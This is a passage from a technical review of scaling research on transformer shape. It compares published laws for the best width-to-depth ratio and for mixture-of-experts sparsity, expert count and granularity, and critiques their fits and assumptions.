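Separation rank measures how well a network can model the dependence between two halves of its input. Any function of both halves can be written as a sum of products, in which one factor depends only on the first half and the other only on the second. The function's separation rank is the smallest number of products needed. A function with rank 1 can't relate the two halves at all.

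To make the mathematics tractable, Levine and colleagues removed the softmax, normalization and nonlinear activation from the network. The simplified network still multiplies inputs together, because each layer uses its input three times, as query, key and value. The number of inputs multiplied together therefore grows roughly as 3^L, where L is the depth. While L is below log₃(d), where d is the width, the logarithm of the separation rank grows about as fast as 3^L and only slowly with width. Above that threshold, the logarithm grows as d·L, so adding layers has no special advantage over adding width.

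The useful depth grows as the logarithm of the width. The theory doesn't determine how deep a real model should be, though, because the threshold for GPT-3's width of 12,288 is only 8.6 layers.

For practical numbers, Levine and colleagues trained ordinary transformers with 6 to 48 layers and between 1 million and 600 million parameters. They compared neighbouring depths at equal size and looked for the width at which the shallower model began to lose. Six such transitions lie almost exactly on a line:

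ln d = 5.039 + 0.0555·L

Each doubling of the width therefore allows about 12.5 more layers. The theoretical threshold rises by only 0.6 layers per doubling, so the experiment supports the logarithmic form but not the derived constant. Among the smallest models, deeper ones did worse than shallow ones of the same size, although the theory predicted no difference. Levine and colleagues therefore treat the line as the best depth for each width.

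This rule has no single exponent. Putting it into N = 12·d²·L gives a local exponent of

1 / (1 + 0.111·L)

which is 0.43 at 12 layers, 1/3 at 18, 0.27 at 24 and 0.10 at 80. The best ratio falls until the model has 18 layers, or about 38 million parameters, and rises from then on.

At 91 billion parameters, Levine and colleagues' rule gives 75 layers of width 10,050, close to the 80 layers given by the Chinchilla regression. The difference grows above that size. For a trillion parameters, Levine and colleagues recommend 95 layers of width 30,100, while the regression gives 153 layers and a constant width-to-depth ratio of 64 gives 273.

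They estimate the model size at which 100 layers is best, with a margin of error of 20%. That margin covers the statistical error, assuming the logarithmic form still holds beyond 36 layers, the deepest transition they measured. The form fits their measured range well, whereas a power law drawn through the two ends of the line would overestimate the width at 18 layers by more than 40%.

Liu and colleagues give a reason to doubt that the best depth keeps growing only as the logarithm of width. Such growth implies that the penalty for limited depth shrinks exponentially as layers are added. Loss at the best shape would then not follow a clean power law in parameter count N, but in large models it appears to.

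### Small models deepen faster

Sun and colleagues looked at still smaller models. They trained 152 shapes at 12 sizes between 0.3 and 50 million parameters, on text split into single bytes, and fitted a curve for the best depth:

L ≈ 5.3·(N/10⁶)^0.46

Width then grows as N^0.27, so the best ratio falls as models grow. This appears to contradict the regression, though it agrees quite well with Levine and colleagues, whose line has an average exponent of 0.44 between 3 million and 50 million parameters. The two studies used different data and vocabularies, which makes the agreement more convincing.

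The exponent of 0.46 is less certain. Among the shapes that Sun and colleagues trained, the best depth rose from 6 layers at the smallest size to 40 at the largest, which corresponds to an exponent of 0.37. Their fitted curve rises from 3 layers to 32 over the same range. When they left out one size at a time and predicted its losses, the curve did slightly better than a model with separate width and depth terms, with a typical error of 0.070 rather than 0.072. But the shapes the curve selected were on average 0.006 worse than the best available, compared with 0.0016 for the model with separate terms.

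Sun and colleagues also suggest why some shapes do better. For each trained model, they measured how strongly its output responds to small changes in its input. At every size from 10 million parameters up, shapes with a weaker response had lower loss, and the correlation between the two measures was at least 0.95. They infer that a good shape amplifies errors less. But at 1 and 1.6 million parameters the correlation was slightly negative. The response measure also doesn't predict in advance which depth will be best.

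For the 91-billion-parameter model, the fitted curve would give about 1,000 layers of width 2,800. Sun and colleagues don't propose this shape, and they state that they have no rule for large-scale training. They used models with a context of 256 bytes and attention heads of length 4, and didn't tune the training settings separately for each depth.

As a check at larger sizes, the best models in Dey and colleagues' CompleteP experiment had about 16 layers at 50 million parameters, 24 at 300 million and 32 at 1.5 billion. Depth doubled while parameter count grew 30-fold, so depth grew roughly as parameter count to the power of 0.20. Levine and colleagues' line gives an exponent of 0.23 over the same range.

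This is the most direct evidence that the best ratio rises, but the grid was coarse. At the largest size, the same configuration could have won if the true best ratio were anywhere between about 42 and 95. Even if 16 layers is exactly right at the smallest size, the exponent could be anywhere from 0.12 to 0.28, and an error in that layer count would widen the range.

### When the data set the exponent

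In the solvable model of Bordelon and colleagues, whether the best ratio of width to depth stays constant depends on the training data. Each layer performs one step of gradient descent on a linear regression problem in the model's context. The variance of the inputs in the k-th direction falls as k^(−ν).

A model of width d can work with about d of these directions. L steps of gradient descent can correct errors only in directions whose variance is above roughly 1/L, and there are about L^(1/ν) of those. Adding layers helps until L^(1/ν) reaches d, so the best depth grows as d^ν. In the notation above, r equals ν, so depth grows as N^(ν/(2+ν)).

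The ratio would stay constant only if ν were exactly 1, and the theory gives no reason to expect that value. For the total variance to stay finite as the number of directions grows, ν must be greater than 1, and depth should then grow faster than width. At ν = 2, depth would grow as the square root of N. The regression's exponent of 0.27 would correspond to ν = 0.74.

These numbers don't carry over to language, but the exponents themselves may depend on the data. Liu and Gore hold that data affect mainly the coefficients. Measuring both exponents with the same architecture on two very different kinds of data would help to decide between these views.

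### Three exponents for images

Alabdulmohsin, Zhai and colleagues (2023), in *Getting ViT in Shape*, derived separate growth rates for width, depth and feed-forward width in vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. They varied one dimension at a time and kept the other two so large that they wouldn't hold the model back. For each dimension x, they fitted the error as

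error = α·x^(−p) + (β·x^q + ξ)·C^(−c) + ε

where C is training compute and the other symbols are fitted constants. The first term is the penalty for a small x. The second is the penalty for too little training, which rises with x because a larger model gets through fewer images on the same budget. The best x then grows as C^(c/(p+q)). This exponent came out at 0.22 for width, 0.45 for depth and 0.6 for feed-forward width.

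Each of these values assumes that only one dimension grows. To scale all three together, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues split every increase in compute into three equal factors, one for each dimension, which divides the exponents by 3. The parameter count then grows about 2.5-fold for each tenfold increase in compute, and depth grows as N^0.38.

They started from the best small model in a separate sweep and scaled it up. The change in shape is easy to see:

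| Vision model | Width | Layers | d / L | d_ff / d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best small model | 608 | 10 | 61 | 1.5 |
| SoViT-150m | 880 | 18 | 49 | 2.6 |
| SoViT-400m | 1,152 | 27 | 43 | 3.7 |

The ratio of width to depth falls as these models grow, while the feed-forward ratio (d_ff/d) more than doubles. The feed-forward dimension, d_ff, grows fastest, so a rule that keeps it at 4·d would not fit these models.

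The derived shapes worked well. SoViT-400m scored 90.3% on the ImageNet classification test, against 90.2% for an earlier model with more than twice the parameters and the same pretraining compute. Much of that result comes from choosing a better size. To isolate the effect of shape, the researchers trained a model the same size as SoViT-150m but with the proportions of the standard design, and SoViT-150m did better. But SoViT-400m scored lower than the earlier, larger model on a task that labels every region of an image, 43.7 against 44.8.

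The exponent of 0.38 depends on the equal three-way split, which Alabdulmohsin and colleagues describe as the simplest strategy. If half of each increase, measured on a logarithmic scale, went to depth and a quarter to each of the others, the exponent would be above 0.5. When they repeated the analysis for captioning images and answering questions about them, the three separate exponents hardly changed, at 0.25, 0.49 and 0.62.

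### The claims of "The Depth Delusion"

*The Depth Delusion* makes the strongest claim against depth, arguing that large models such as GPT-3 are several times too deep. It proposes that the best depth grows as C^0.12 and the best width as C^0.34, where C is training compute. It attributes this to the training signal fading on its way back through the layers, so that the early layers of a deep model learn little.

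Parameters grow as depth times width squared, so with these exponents N would have to grow as C^(0.12 + 0.68), or C^0.80. A hundredfold increase in compute would call for a model 40 times larger, compared with 10 times under the Chinchilla result.

The derivation doesn't support the paper's stated numbers. It assumes that the model is below its critical depth, where the paper's penalty for excess layers is zero. Loss then depends on width and depth only through the parameter count, so no ratio is better than another for a model of a given size. The final formula doesn't give the stated numbers either. With the two exponents the paper takes from Kaplan and colleagues, 0.076 and 0.095, it gives about 0.28 for both depth and width.

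The experiments cover 30 models with 27 million to 7 billion parameters, widths from 256 to 4,096 and depths from 2 to 80. The 18 smallest models trained on 6.4 billion tokens each, and the others on up to 140 billion. Each ran with a single random seed. All used the same peak learning rate of 0.0003, although the usual rule for adjusting learning rate to width would change it 16-fold across this range.

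The main exhibit is a pair of models at about 7 billion parameters:

| Layers | Width | d / L | Parameters | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 4,096 | 128 | 6.86 billion | 2.298 |
| 64 | 2,816 | 44 | 6.38 billion | 2.417 |

The deeper model is 7% smaller. Another passage in the paper gives 6.92 and 7.08 billion parameters, which would make the deeper model larger, but the layer formula supports the sizes in the table. The stated compute totals imply that both models were trained on nearly the same amount of data, about 140 billion tokens. Kaplan and colleagues' exponent implies that the difference in size accounts for about 0.013 of the 0.119 gap.

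The remaining gap, 5% of the loss between ratios of 128 and 44, is suspiciously large. In Dey and colleagues' models without a depth rule, the loss differed by only 3.6% between ratios of 62 and 4.6. A likely reason is that the learning rate suited the 32-layer model better, and two runs with one seed aren't enough to rule that out.

The other large models do not fit the proposed law. The best depth was 24 layers at 1.1 billion parameters and 40 at 3.1 billion, so L grew as N to the power of about 0.5, while the law implies 0.15. Two points from a coarse grid are too few to establish either exponent. The practical advice, never to exceed about 2.5·ln(d) layers, would have limited the best 3.1-billion-parameter model to 19 layers.

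The statistical fit has the same problem. It explains 92% of the variation in loss, but the models differ in size by a factor of 250, and most formulas in which larger models do better would explain much of that variation. The fitted exponent for model size has a 95% confidence interval from −0.21 to 0.65, which includes zero, or no effect of size. The experiments do show that very deep models trained with an ordinary recipe can do badly, but the comparison with CompleteP shows this more carefully.

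### The exponents side by side

For text models above about 100 million parameters, the better-supported estimates of the depth exponent lie between 0.2 and 1/3, so the best ratio of width to depth either stays constant or rises slowly as models grow. Only results from very small language models and image models support a falling ratio.

The 91-billion-parameter model would have 123 layers at a constant width-to-depth ratio of 64, or 75 layers by the rule of Levine and colleagues. If Liu and Gore's fit is right, the 75-layer model's loss is only 0.005 higher, but making up that difference would take about a fifth more compute. If the true curve is as flat as the controlled experiments suggest, the difference in loss is smaller.

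| Work | Exponent of L in N | Domain | Range of scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and Gore, theory | 0.33 | Text | Large, well-trained models |
| Liu and Gore, free exponents | 0.31 | Text | Chinchilla runs, up to 16 billion parameters |
| Liu and colleagues, free exponents | 0.29 | Text | Chinchilla runs, up to 16 billion |
| Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, regression | 0.27 | Text, depths chosen by designers | Chinchilla models, up to 16 billion |
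| Dey and colleagues, best shapes tested | about 0.20 | Text | 50 million to 1.5 billion |
| Levine and colleagues | 0.43 at 12 layers, 0.27 at 24, 0.10 at 80 | Text | 1 to 600 million, extrapolated to 1 trillion |
| *The Depth Delusion*, stated law | 0.15 | Text | 27 million to 7 billion |
| *The Depth Delusion*, best depths tested | about 0.5 | Text | 1.1 and 3.1 billion |
| Sun and colleagues | 0.46 | Text as bytes | 0.3 to 50 million |
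| Alabdulmohsin and colleagues | 0.38 | Images | Up to 428 million |
| Bordelon and colleagues | ν/(2+ν) | Linear regression in context | Theory |

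## How many experts should a model have, and how large should each be?

The 91-billion-parameter model is dense. With the same 10²⁴ operations, a developer could replace the feed-forward part of each layer with a mixture of experts. The developer would then choose how many experts a layer holds, how many of them process each token and how wide each one is. People often blur these choices together as the "number of experts", although each affects the parameter counts differently.

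### What each choice does to the parameter counts

For example, a layer of width 2,048 with ordinary attention has 16.8 million attention parameters. The layer in this example also has 64 gated experts, each with an inner width of 1,024 and 6.3 million parameters, and the router sends each token to 4 of them.

| Change to the layer | Experts | Used per token | Inner width | Total | Active | N / N_a |
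|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64 | 4 | 1,024 | 419 million | 42 million | 10 |
| Twice as many experts | 128 | 4 | 1,024 | 822 million | 42 million | 19.6 |
| Twice as many used | 64 | 8 | 1,024 | 419 million | 67 million | 6.3 |
| Experts half as wide | 64 | 4 | 512 | 218 million | 29 million | 7.4 |
| Each expert split in two | 128 | 8 | 512 | 419 million | 42 million | 10 |

Routing each token to more of the existing experts raises only the active parameter count, while making each expert narrower lowers both the active and total counts. Splitting experts into smaller ones and activating proportionally more of them changes neither count, so granularity, or how finely the experts are divided, can vary independently of model size.

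Researchers measure sparsity and granularity in different ways. In the unchanged layer, 4 of the 64 experts are active, an activation ratio of 6.25%, but 10% of the parameters are active because every token also passes through attention. The layer's sparsity is therefore 93.75% when measured by idle experts and 90% when measured by idle parameters. Three definitions of granularity in use give this layer values of 4, 5 and 8.

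### Why extra experts once seemed to stop helping

Early evidence suggested that experts were useful mainly in smaller models. Clark and colleagues (2022), in *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models*, varied model size and the number of experts on a fixed dataset. They concluded that MoE models were more efficient than dense ones only up to a certain size. Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues (2025), in *Joint MoE Scaling Laws*, give their formula as

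loss = a·Ê^δ·N_a^(α + γ·ln Ê)

where Ê is the number of experts, adjusted so that its effect levels off at very large numbers. On a logarithmic scale, experts change the loss by (δ + γ·ln N_a)·ln Ê. With δ negative and γ positive, extra experts help less as the active parameters increase, and the benefit disappears when ln N_a reaches −δ/γ.

Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues challenged this conclusion in *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts* (2024). According to *Parameters vs FLOPs* (Abnar, Shah and colleagues, 2025), Krajewski's team attributed the shrinking gains partly to fixing the number of training tokens and the size of the experts. When they varied granularity and training length, MoE models could beat dense ones at any compute budget.

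The 2025 law of Ludziejewski and colleagues shows how fixed data can produce the earlier result. It keeps Clark and colleagues' expression and adds a similar term for the number of training tokens D:

loss = a·Ê^δ·N_a^(α + γ·ln Ê) + b·Ê^ω·D^(β + ζ·ln Ê) + c

The scaling law was fitted to more than 280 models with up to 2.7 billion active and 5 billion total parameters. Each model had between 1 and 32 experts per layer and used one per layer for each token. In the fitted law's parameter term, the benefit of extra experts still shrinks as models grow and disappears at roughly 13 billion active parameters. But in the data term, extra experts start to help at about 2 billion tokens and help more as data increases.

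The same formula can predict that the advantage of using experts shrinks or grows with model size, depending on how much data the larger models receive. If active parameters grow from 100 million to 1 billion and every model trains on 20 billion tokens, the advantage of 32 experts over a dense model falls from 12.9% to 10.1% of the reducible loss. If the data grow with the model, at 20 tokens per active parameter, the advantage rises from 7.0% to 10.1%.

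### Sparser models keep winning when total size is free

For a fixed compute budget with no limit on total parameters, sparser models did better in the recent studies that let total size vary, within the ranges tested. Abnar and colleagues trained models at budgets from 3 × 10¹⁹ to 10²¹ operations, with between 0% and 98% of the experts idle. At every budget, loss fell as sparsity rose. The best total size grew and the best active size shrank, so the sparser models had more capacity and trained on more tokens.

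In *Towards Greater Leverage*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured this advantage as efficiency leverage, the compute a dense model needs to reach a given loss divided by the compute an MoE needs. They trained over 300 models with up to 28 billion parameters. In the main experiment, they fixed compute per token and increased the number of experts from 2 to 256, which lowered the activation ratio from 100% to 0.8%. The lowest ratio gave the lowest loss at every compute budget from 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²⁰ operations.

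Their fitted law combines the activation ratio A, the compute budget C and the granularity G:

leverage = Â^(1.23 − 0.0761·log C − 0.117·log G + 0.0167·(log G)²)

Here Â is approximately A + 0.016, and G is twice the model's width divided by the expert's inner width. Taking log C to base 10 and log G to base 2 reproduces the published prediction of a leverage above 7 at 10²² operations. With G at 12, the law gives:

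| Activation ratio | Leverage at 10²⁰ operations | Leverage at 10²² operations |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 2.6 | 3.6 |
| 3.1% | 4.5 | 7.2 |
| 0.8% | 6.4 | 11 |

A hundredfold increase in compute makes every MoE in the table more attractive, but the lowest activation ratio remains the best choice. Returns diminish as the ratio falls. Going from 3.1% to 0.8% takes four times as many experts but raises the leverage by only about half. The 0.016 added to A also caps the leverage at about 14.5 for a budget of 10²², however many experts the model has.

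To test the prediction, Tian and colleagues trained an MoE with 0.85 billion active and 17.5 billion total parameters, and a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters, on the same trillion tokens. The MoE reached a slightly lower loss with about a seventh of the compute. But it needs almost three times as much memory for its weights, which efficiency leverage does not take into account.

The sparsity study behind Kimi K2, Moonshot's trillion-parameter model of 2025, also held the active parameters fixed, as Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026) note in *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*. Adding experts this way increases memory use and communication, but not compute per token.

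Sarkar and colleagues at Amazon repeated the exercise in about 150 training runs, varying both active parameters (from 104 million to 2.7 billion) and total parameters (up to 79 billion). For a given compute budget, loss kept falling as the share of inactive parameters rose to about 98%, the highest they tested. They don't claim that the trend continues towards 100%, because their formula contains penalties that eventually outweigh the gains.

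Statistical theory gives a weak reason to expect that a large pool of experts does little harm. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (Zoubeirou a Mayaki, 2026) derives an upper limit on the error of an idealized MoE. The part of the limit due to estimating weights from limited data depends on the active parameters. Routing adds a term proportional to K·ln(e·E/K), where E is the total number of experts, K is the number used per token, and e is the base of natural logarithms. With 8 experts used per token, increasing the total from 64 to 256 raises this term by only 45%. But this is a worst-case limit and can't be used to predict how much a language model gains from the extra experts.

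### A memory limit can reverse the answer

If the total parameter count is fixed, a sparser model has fewer active parameters. Abnar and colleagues found that loss then follows a U-shaped curve as sparsity increases. The best sparsity rises with total size. Below about 500 million parameters, dense models were best at most budgets.

Their paper is inconsistent about how compute affects the best sparsity. In the main analysis and an appendix, the best sparsity falls as the compute budget grows at a fixed total model size, but in the discussion it rises. The first result is more plausible because a larger budget already allows training on plenty of data, so the computation saved by using fewer parameters per token helps less.

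The law of Ludziejewski and colleagues supports this reading. Suppose a model and its key-value cache for 16,000 tokens must fit in 80 gigabytes, the memory of one H100 chip. At two bytes per number, that memory holds 40 billion numbers. Each of their models has one layer for every 64 units of width d, and each layer has 4·d² attention parameters and 9·d² parameters per expert.

For 16 experts, these conditions give a width of about 2,500, with 36.8 billion total and 3.5 billion active parameters. A budget of 10²² operations is enough for 482 billion training tokens. Substituting these values into the law gives a loss of 2.113. The table repeats the calculation for other numbers of experts and for a budget 100 times larger.

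| Experts | Total parameters | Active parameters | Loss at 10²² | Loss at 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (dense) | 26.9 billion | 26.9 billion | 2.157 | 1.916 |
| 4 | 32.9 billion | 10.9 billion | 2.128 | 1.931 |
| 16 | 36.8 billion | 3.5 billion | 2.113 | 1.974 |
| 32 | 37.9 billion | 1.9 billion | 2.118 | 2.006 |

(At 10²² operations, the best dense model has only 18.8 billion parameters and doesn't fill the memory. Its loss is the one in the table.)

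A model with 16 experts does best at a budget of 10²² operations, while a dense model does best at 10²⁴. Data is scarce at the smaller budget, and the 16-expert model trains on more than five times as many tokens as the dense one. At the larger budget, even the dense model trains on 6.2 trillion tokens, so its larger active size matters more. With 640 gigabytes of memory, the recommendation is at least 32 experts at 10²² operations and 16 at 10²⁴.

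The column for 10²⁴ is a long extrapolation. The 16-expert model would train on 48 trillion tokens, or about 14,000 per active parameter, and Ludziejewski and colleagues warn that their law is uncertain for models trained far past the compute-optimal point. The losses at 10²² are also close together, so 8 or 32 experts could be as good a choice there as 16.

One study directly supports the claim that an MoE can beat a dense model within a fixed memory budget. It compared models with 1, 2 and 4 experts, all with 1.1 billion total parameters and equal training compute. The 2- and 4-expert models reached a lower loss than the dense model, even when the dense model had trained past its compute-optimal point, and needed 36% and 61% fewer operations per token, respectively. The study's rule of thumb is that an MoE with E experts, where E is at most 8, beats a compute-optimal dense model of the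 same total size if it trains on E times as many tokens.

### The same total size and the same data

Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts*, report an optimum that is much less sparse than most published models. Their law comes from 446 experiments at Tencent. The models used for fitting had 133 million to 3.4 billion total parameters and trained on 10 to 50 billion tokens:

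loss = (e·K + f/K + m·s² + n·s)·(1/N^α + k/N_a^α + h·N_a/N) + a/N^α + b/D^β + c/N_a^α + ε

K is the number of experts each token uses, and s is the fraction of those experts that are shared by all tokens. Predictions stayed accurate for models with up to 9 billion parameters trained on up to 100 billion tokens.

According to the law, the best active share of parameters is 40% for a 30-billion-parameter model and 20% for a trillion-parameter one. A model the size of Kimi K2 would then have 204 billion active parameters, compared with Kimi K2's actual 32 billion.

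This optimum results from how the experiment varied the active share. Zhao and colleagues held K and the total size constant, so they could raise N_a only by making the experts wider and fewer. Beyond some point, the router has too few experts to choose from. They note that loss generally falls if N_a rises by activating more experts instead. The optimum does not reflect a saving in compute, because the calculation fixes the amount of data and lets compute grow with N_a.

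They also calculate a practical optimum, the point at which activating another 1% of the parameters lowers the loss by less than a chosen threshold. For a trillion-parameter model, the optimal active share is 11% with a threshold of 0.001 and 5% with a threshold of 0.005. Because the threshold is arbitrary, the optimum's agreement with published models is weak support for the law.

Another concern is that Zhao and colleagues used the same peak learning rate for all their model sizes, which could have biased the comparison towards denser models. Ludziejewski and colleagues found that the best rate falls as the number of experts rises, to about 42% of the dense value for 32 experts, and that ignoring this clearly hurt the sparser models.

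### One formula, four answers

These studies disagree less about the effect of experts than about what to hold constant. The law of Sarkar and colleagues makes this visible, because it separates the quantities:

loss = a/N^α + b/D^β + c/(1−S)^λ + j/((1−S)^δ·N^γ·G^η) + e

S is the share of idle parameters, and G is 2.5 times the model's width divided by the expert's inner width. With the published coefficients and G at 4, minimizing the loss under different constraints gives:

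| What stays fixed | What can change | Best share of idle parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 5 billion active parameters, training data | Total parameters | about 99% |
| 40 billion total parameters, 10²² operations | Active parameters and data | about 98% |
| 40 billion total parameters, 10²⁴ operations | Active parameters and data | about 80% |
| 40 billion total parameters, training data | Active parameters | 0% (dense) |

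With active parameters and data fixed, more experts add capacity without adding compute. With total size and compute fixed, more experts free compute for training on more data, which helps less when the compute budget is large. With total size and data fixed, inactive parameters bring no benefit. In this last case, the formula predicts that a dense model is best, whereas the formula of Zhao and colleagues predicts that an active share of about 40% is best. They differ because the first formula has no penalty for having a few very wide experts.

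The directions are more reliable than the percentages, because all four answers lie outside the range of the experiments in at least one respect. The second row implies about 2,500 training tokens per active parameter, but the models used for the fit had at most 70. The individual coefficients also mean little on their own. Abnar and colleagues fitted a similar formula without G and got a negative λ, while Sarkar and colleagues got a positive one. Sarkar and colleagues list λ among the coefficients that their data determine only in combination.

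A developer who rents a cluster for a month is limited by hardware and time. Very sparse models spend more time moving tokens between chips, so they complete fewer useful operations in the same number of hours. When Sarkar and colleagues fixed the hardware and the training time instead of the number of operations, the best share of idle parameters was between 91.5% and 96.3%. They varied the training time from 10 to 40 days and the cluster from 128 to 1,024 GPUs, and found no steady trend towards sparser models.

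That range corresponds to expansion ratios of 12 to 27, or 1.1 to 2.5 trillion total parameters for a model with 91 billion active parameters. It comes from a loss law and a simulation of Amazon's hardware, so the optimum may differ on other clusters. It is still the most useful of these results for a developer with plenty of memory and a fixed number of GPU hours.

### How finely to divide the experts

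Once the total and active parameter counts are fixed, the remaining choice is between a few wide experts and many narrow ones. Narrow experts give the router more combinations to choose from, but they make routing harder to balance, and each expert does less computation.

Tian and colleagues define granularity as 2·d/d_expert, where d is the width of the model and d_expert is the width of each expert. They varied it from 2 to 16 by increasing the number of experts from 64 to 512 and shrinking each in proportion. At every budget they tested, loss fell and then rose as granularity increased. It was lowest at a granularity of around 12, where each expert is about a sixth as wide as the model. When the router spread tokens unevenly, the best expert width was larger.

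This contrasts with Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues' finding that finer experts improve performance. Part of the difference comes from how the two studies define granularity. The 2024 law defines it as 4·d/d_expert, so a value of 12 in the newer study is 24 in the 2024 law.

Sarkar and colleagues found that measured loss fell until granularity (G), which they define as 2.5·d/d_expert, reached 4, then levelled off or rose slightly at 8. These values are 3.2 and 6.4 on Tian and colleagues' scale, so the gains ended at wider experts than in the earlier study. The formula Sarkar and colleagues fitted misses this levelling off and predicts that loss keeps falling as experts get narrower. In that formula, the penalty that combines sparsity and size shrinks almost in proportion to G, which may explain why granularity matters most in sparse models.

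Zhao and colleagues' law expresses the choice as K, the number of experts used per token. Minimizing e·K + f/K gives K = √(f/e), or about 6.8, for any model size. With 384 experts and an activation ratio of 3.1%, Tian and colleagues' optimum is 12 experts per token. This difference has little effect on loss under Zhao and colleagues' law, which stays within 0.001 of its minimum from roughly 4 to 12 experts per token for a model like Kimi K2, which uses 9.

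Wider experts again suit the hardware better. For most of the clusters that Sarkar and colleagues simulated, the best granularity was 4 by their definition. In a model of width 6,144, that means experts 3,840 wide, compared with 1,024 at Tian and colleagues' optimum. Loss varies little near the optimum, so a developer can reasonably start with experts between a sixth and a half of the model's width and choose among them by measured training speed.

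Shared experts matter less. Tian and colleagues found that some shared capacity was better than none, and that the best amount fell as compute grew. They recommend a single shared expert for large runs. Zhao and colleagues found that the best share was 31% of the experts in use, but that going as low as 13% usually raises the loss by less than 0.001. With 7 experts in use, either one or two shared experts would work. Some successful models, including Qwen3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss, have none.

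### Memorization and reasoning

Extra experts may lower the average loss mainly by storing more facts. Jelassi and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Mixture of Parrots*. According to Abnar and colleagues' summary, MoE models improved efficiently on memorization tasks as the number of experts grew, but their reasoning levelled off and fell behind that of dense models with the same total parameters.

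Comparing an MoE with a dense model of the same total size favours the dense model, which does far more computation per token. The comparison shows that inactive parameters can't replace computation in reasoning, but not that an MoE reasons worse than a dense model that uses the same computation per token.

Abnar and colleagues compared models at equal pretraining loss instead. On tests of language understanding, common sense and world knowledge, a model's score depended on its loss and hardly at all on its sparsity. On reading comprehension, sparser models did somewhat worse. The researchers suspect this is because sparser models do less computation per token, but they say this needs further analysis.

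If they are right, generating more tokens should help. In another experiment, they prompted models to write out intermediate steps, and the MoE models gained more from this than dense models with similar numbers of active parameters. Tian and colleagues' 17.5-billion-parameter MoE also scored slightly higher across a set of tasks than the 6.1-billion-parameter dense model trained on the same data, despite having a seventh as many active parameters. The evidence therefore doesn't rule out very sparse models for reasoning, but it suggests that a developer should check reasoning scores before cutting active parameters based on a loss curve, particularly if the model has to answer without writing out intermediate steps.

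### Should sparsity grow with the model?

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's forecasting recipe makes the expansion ratio grow as the square root of d·d_ff. Under their rule for depth, the ratio therefore grows as N^0.27. This is not far from Zhao and colleagues' result that the best expansion ratio grows as N^0.19, although their optimum assumes fixed data and a fixed number of active experts.

The trend depends on the constraint. Under the efficiency-leverage law, the largest available pool of experts is always best, so the law sets no growth rate. The best ratio showed no clear trend with budget on a fixed cluster, and it falls as compute grows when memory is fixed. The square-root rule therefore makes sense only if memory grows with compute, and even then no experiment supports that exponent.

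The rule's level is easier to judge than its slope. At a trillion total parameters, the rule gives an expansion ratio of 6.7, while Sarkar and colleagues' cluster simulations support ratios of 12 to 27 and Kimi K2 has a ratio of 31. The factor of 8 that the rule is based on now looks low.

For the training run of 10²⁷ operations, the rule gave a ratio of 12.5, at the bottom of the range from the cluster simulations. If the ratio were 27 and the recipe's 20 tokens per total parameter stayed the same, the forecast would rise from 10.2 to 15 trillion total parameters and the active count would fall from 0.82 to 0.56 trillion.

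## Can width, depth and experts be solved for together?

Most of the rules so far set one part of the shape and take the rest as given. Wan and colleagues made the most complete attempt to choose everything jointly. They trained over 670 MoE models at six compute budgets from 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²⁰ operations, and derived a recipe that turns a budget into a full list of layer sizes. The recipe still needs several inputs, and one of them, the number of attention heads, strongly affects depth.

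### Why one measure of size is not enough

In an MoE model with a fixed number of experts, a designer can shrink attention and widen the experts without changing compute per token, but this raises the total parameter count. With 288 routed experts, 8 of them active, and one shared expert, each parameter added to the active experts adds about 31 idle ones. A comparison at equal compute per token can therefore favour the model with the most parameters.

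Three of the models trained at 10²⁰ operations illustrate the problem. The dimensions below come from matching the models' reported sizes to the configurations in the paper's appendix.

| Compute per token | Active parameters | Total parameters | Width | Layers | Expert width | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.02 billion | 0.336 billion | 5.28 billion | 1,664 | 20 | 208 | 2.125 |
| 3.03 billion | 0.380 billion | 9.90 billion | 1,112 | 15 | 784 | 2.102 |
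| 3.01 billion | 0.334 billion | 10.02 billion | 304 | 20 | 2,528 | 2.226 |

The model of width 1,112 has nearly twice the total parameters of the widest model, which has width 1,664, and its loss is 1.1% lower. The model of width 304 also has nearly twice the total parameters of the widest model, but its loss is 4.8% higher. Its experts are eight times as wide as the vectors they work on. To separate the effects of shape and size, Wan and colleagues hold compute per token (M), active parameters (N_a) and total parameters (N) all fixed.

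### Three equations and sixteen quantities

Write h for the combined length of the query heads, h_kv for the combined length of the key heads, and S for the context length. The model has L_d dense layers and L_m MoE layers, so L = L_d + L_m. Each MoE layer has E routed experts of inner width d_m and uses K of them per token, plus the shared expert. The three constraints are

M = 6·N_a + 6·S·h·L

N_a = 2·(h + h_kv)·d·L + 9·d²·L_d + 3·d·d_m·(K + 1)·L_m

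N = N_a + 3·d·d_m·(E − K)·L_m

M counts both the forward and the backward pass, so total training compute is M·D. The first term is the usual 6 operations per active parameter, and the second is the cost of comparing queries with keys and mixing the values. (The version of this equation in the paper's main text multiplies the first term by L as well. That must be a misprint, because it would give an 18-layer model 13 times its intended compute.)

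The equation for N_a sums the parameters in the attention matrices, the feed-forward parts of the dense layers and the active experts. The feed-forward part of each dense layer is gated and has a ratio of 3, so it has 9·d² parameters. The last equation adds the idle experts.

The full problem has sixteen quantities. A scaling law for M and D, together with fixed values for the context (8,192 tokens), the experts and the attention heads (set separately for each budget), reduces them to seven: M, N_a, N, d, L_d, L_m and d_m. The three equations leave four of these free, and the team chose M, N_a, N and the width d as the free variables.

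Testing six values of every quantity in all combinations would take 2.8 trillion models for sixteen quantities and 1,296 for four.

### What the equations imply about depth

Rearranging the first equation gives the number of layers directly:

L = (M − 6·N_a) / (6·S·h)

Width does not appear in it, so fixing M, N_a and the attention heads also fixes the depth. Changing the width can then only move parameters between attention, dense layers and experts.

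Wan and colleagues list 42 model shapes that they used to find the best width at 10²⁰ operations. Model width ranges from 1,024 to 1,864, but every model has 18 or 19 layers. As model width rises, the number of dense layers falls from 7 to 1 and expert width falls from 880 to 296. So this sweep trades model width against dense layers and expert width, rather than against depth as Kaplan and colleagues did. The team's separate test of expert width relative to model width varies the same tradeoff.

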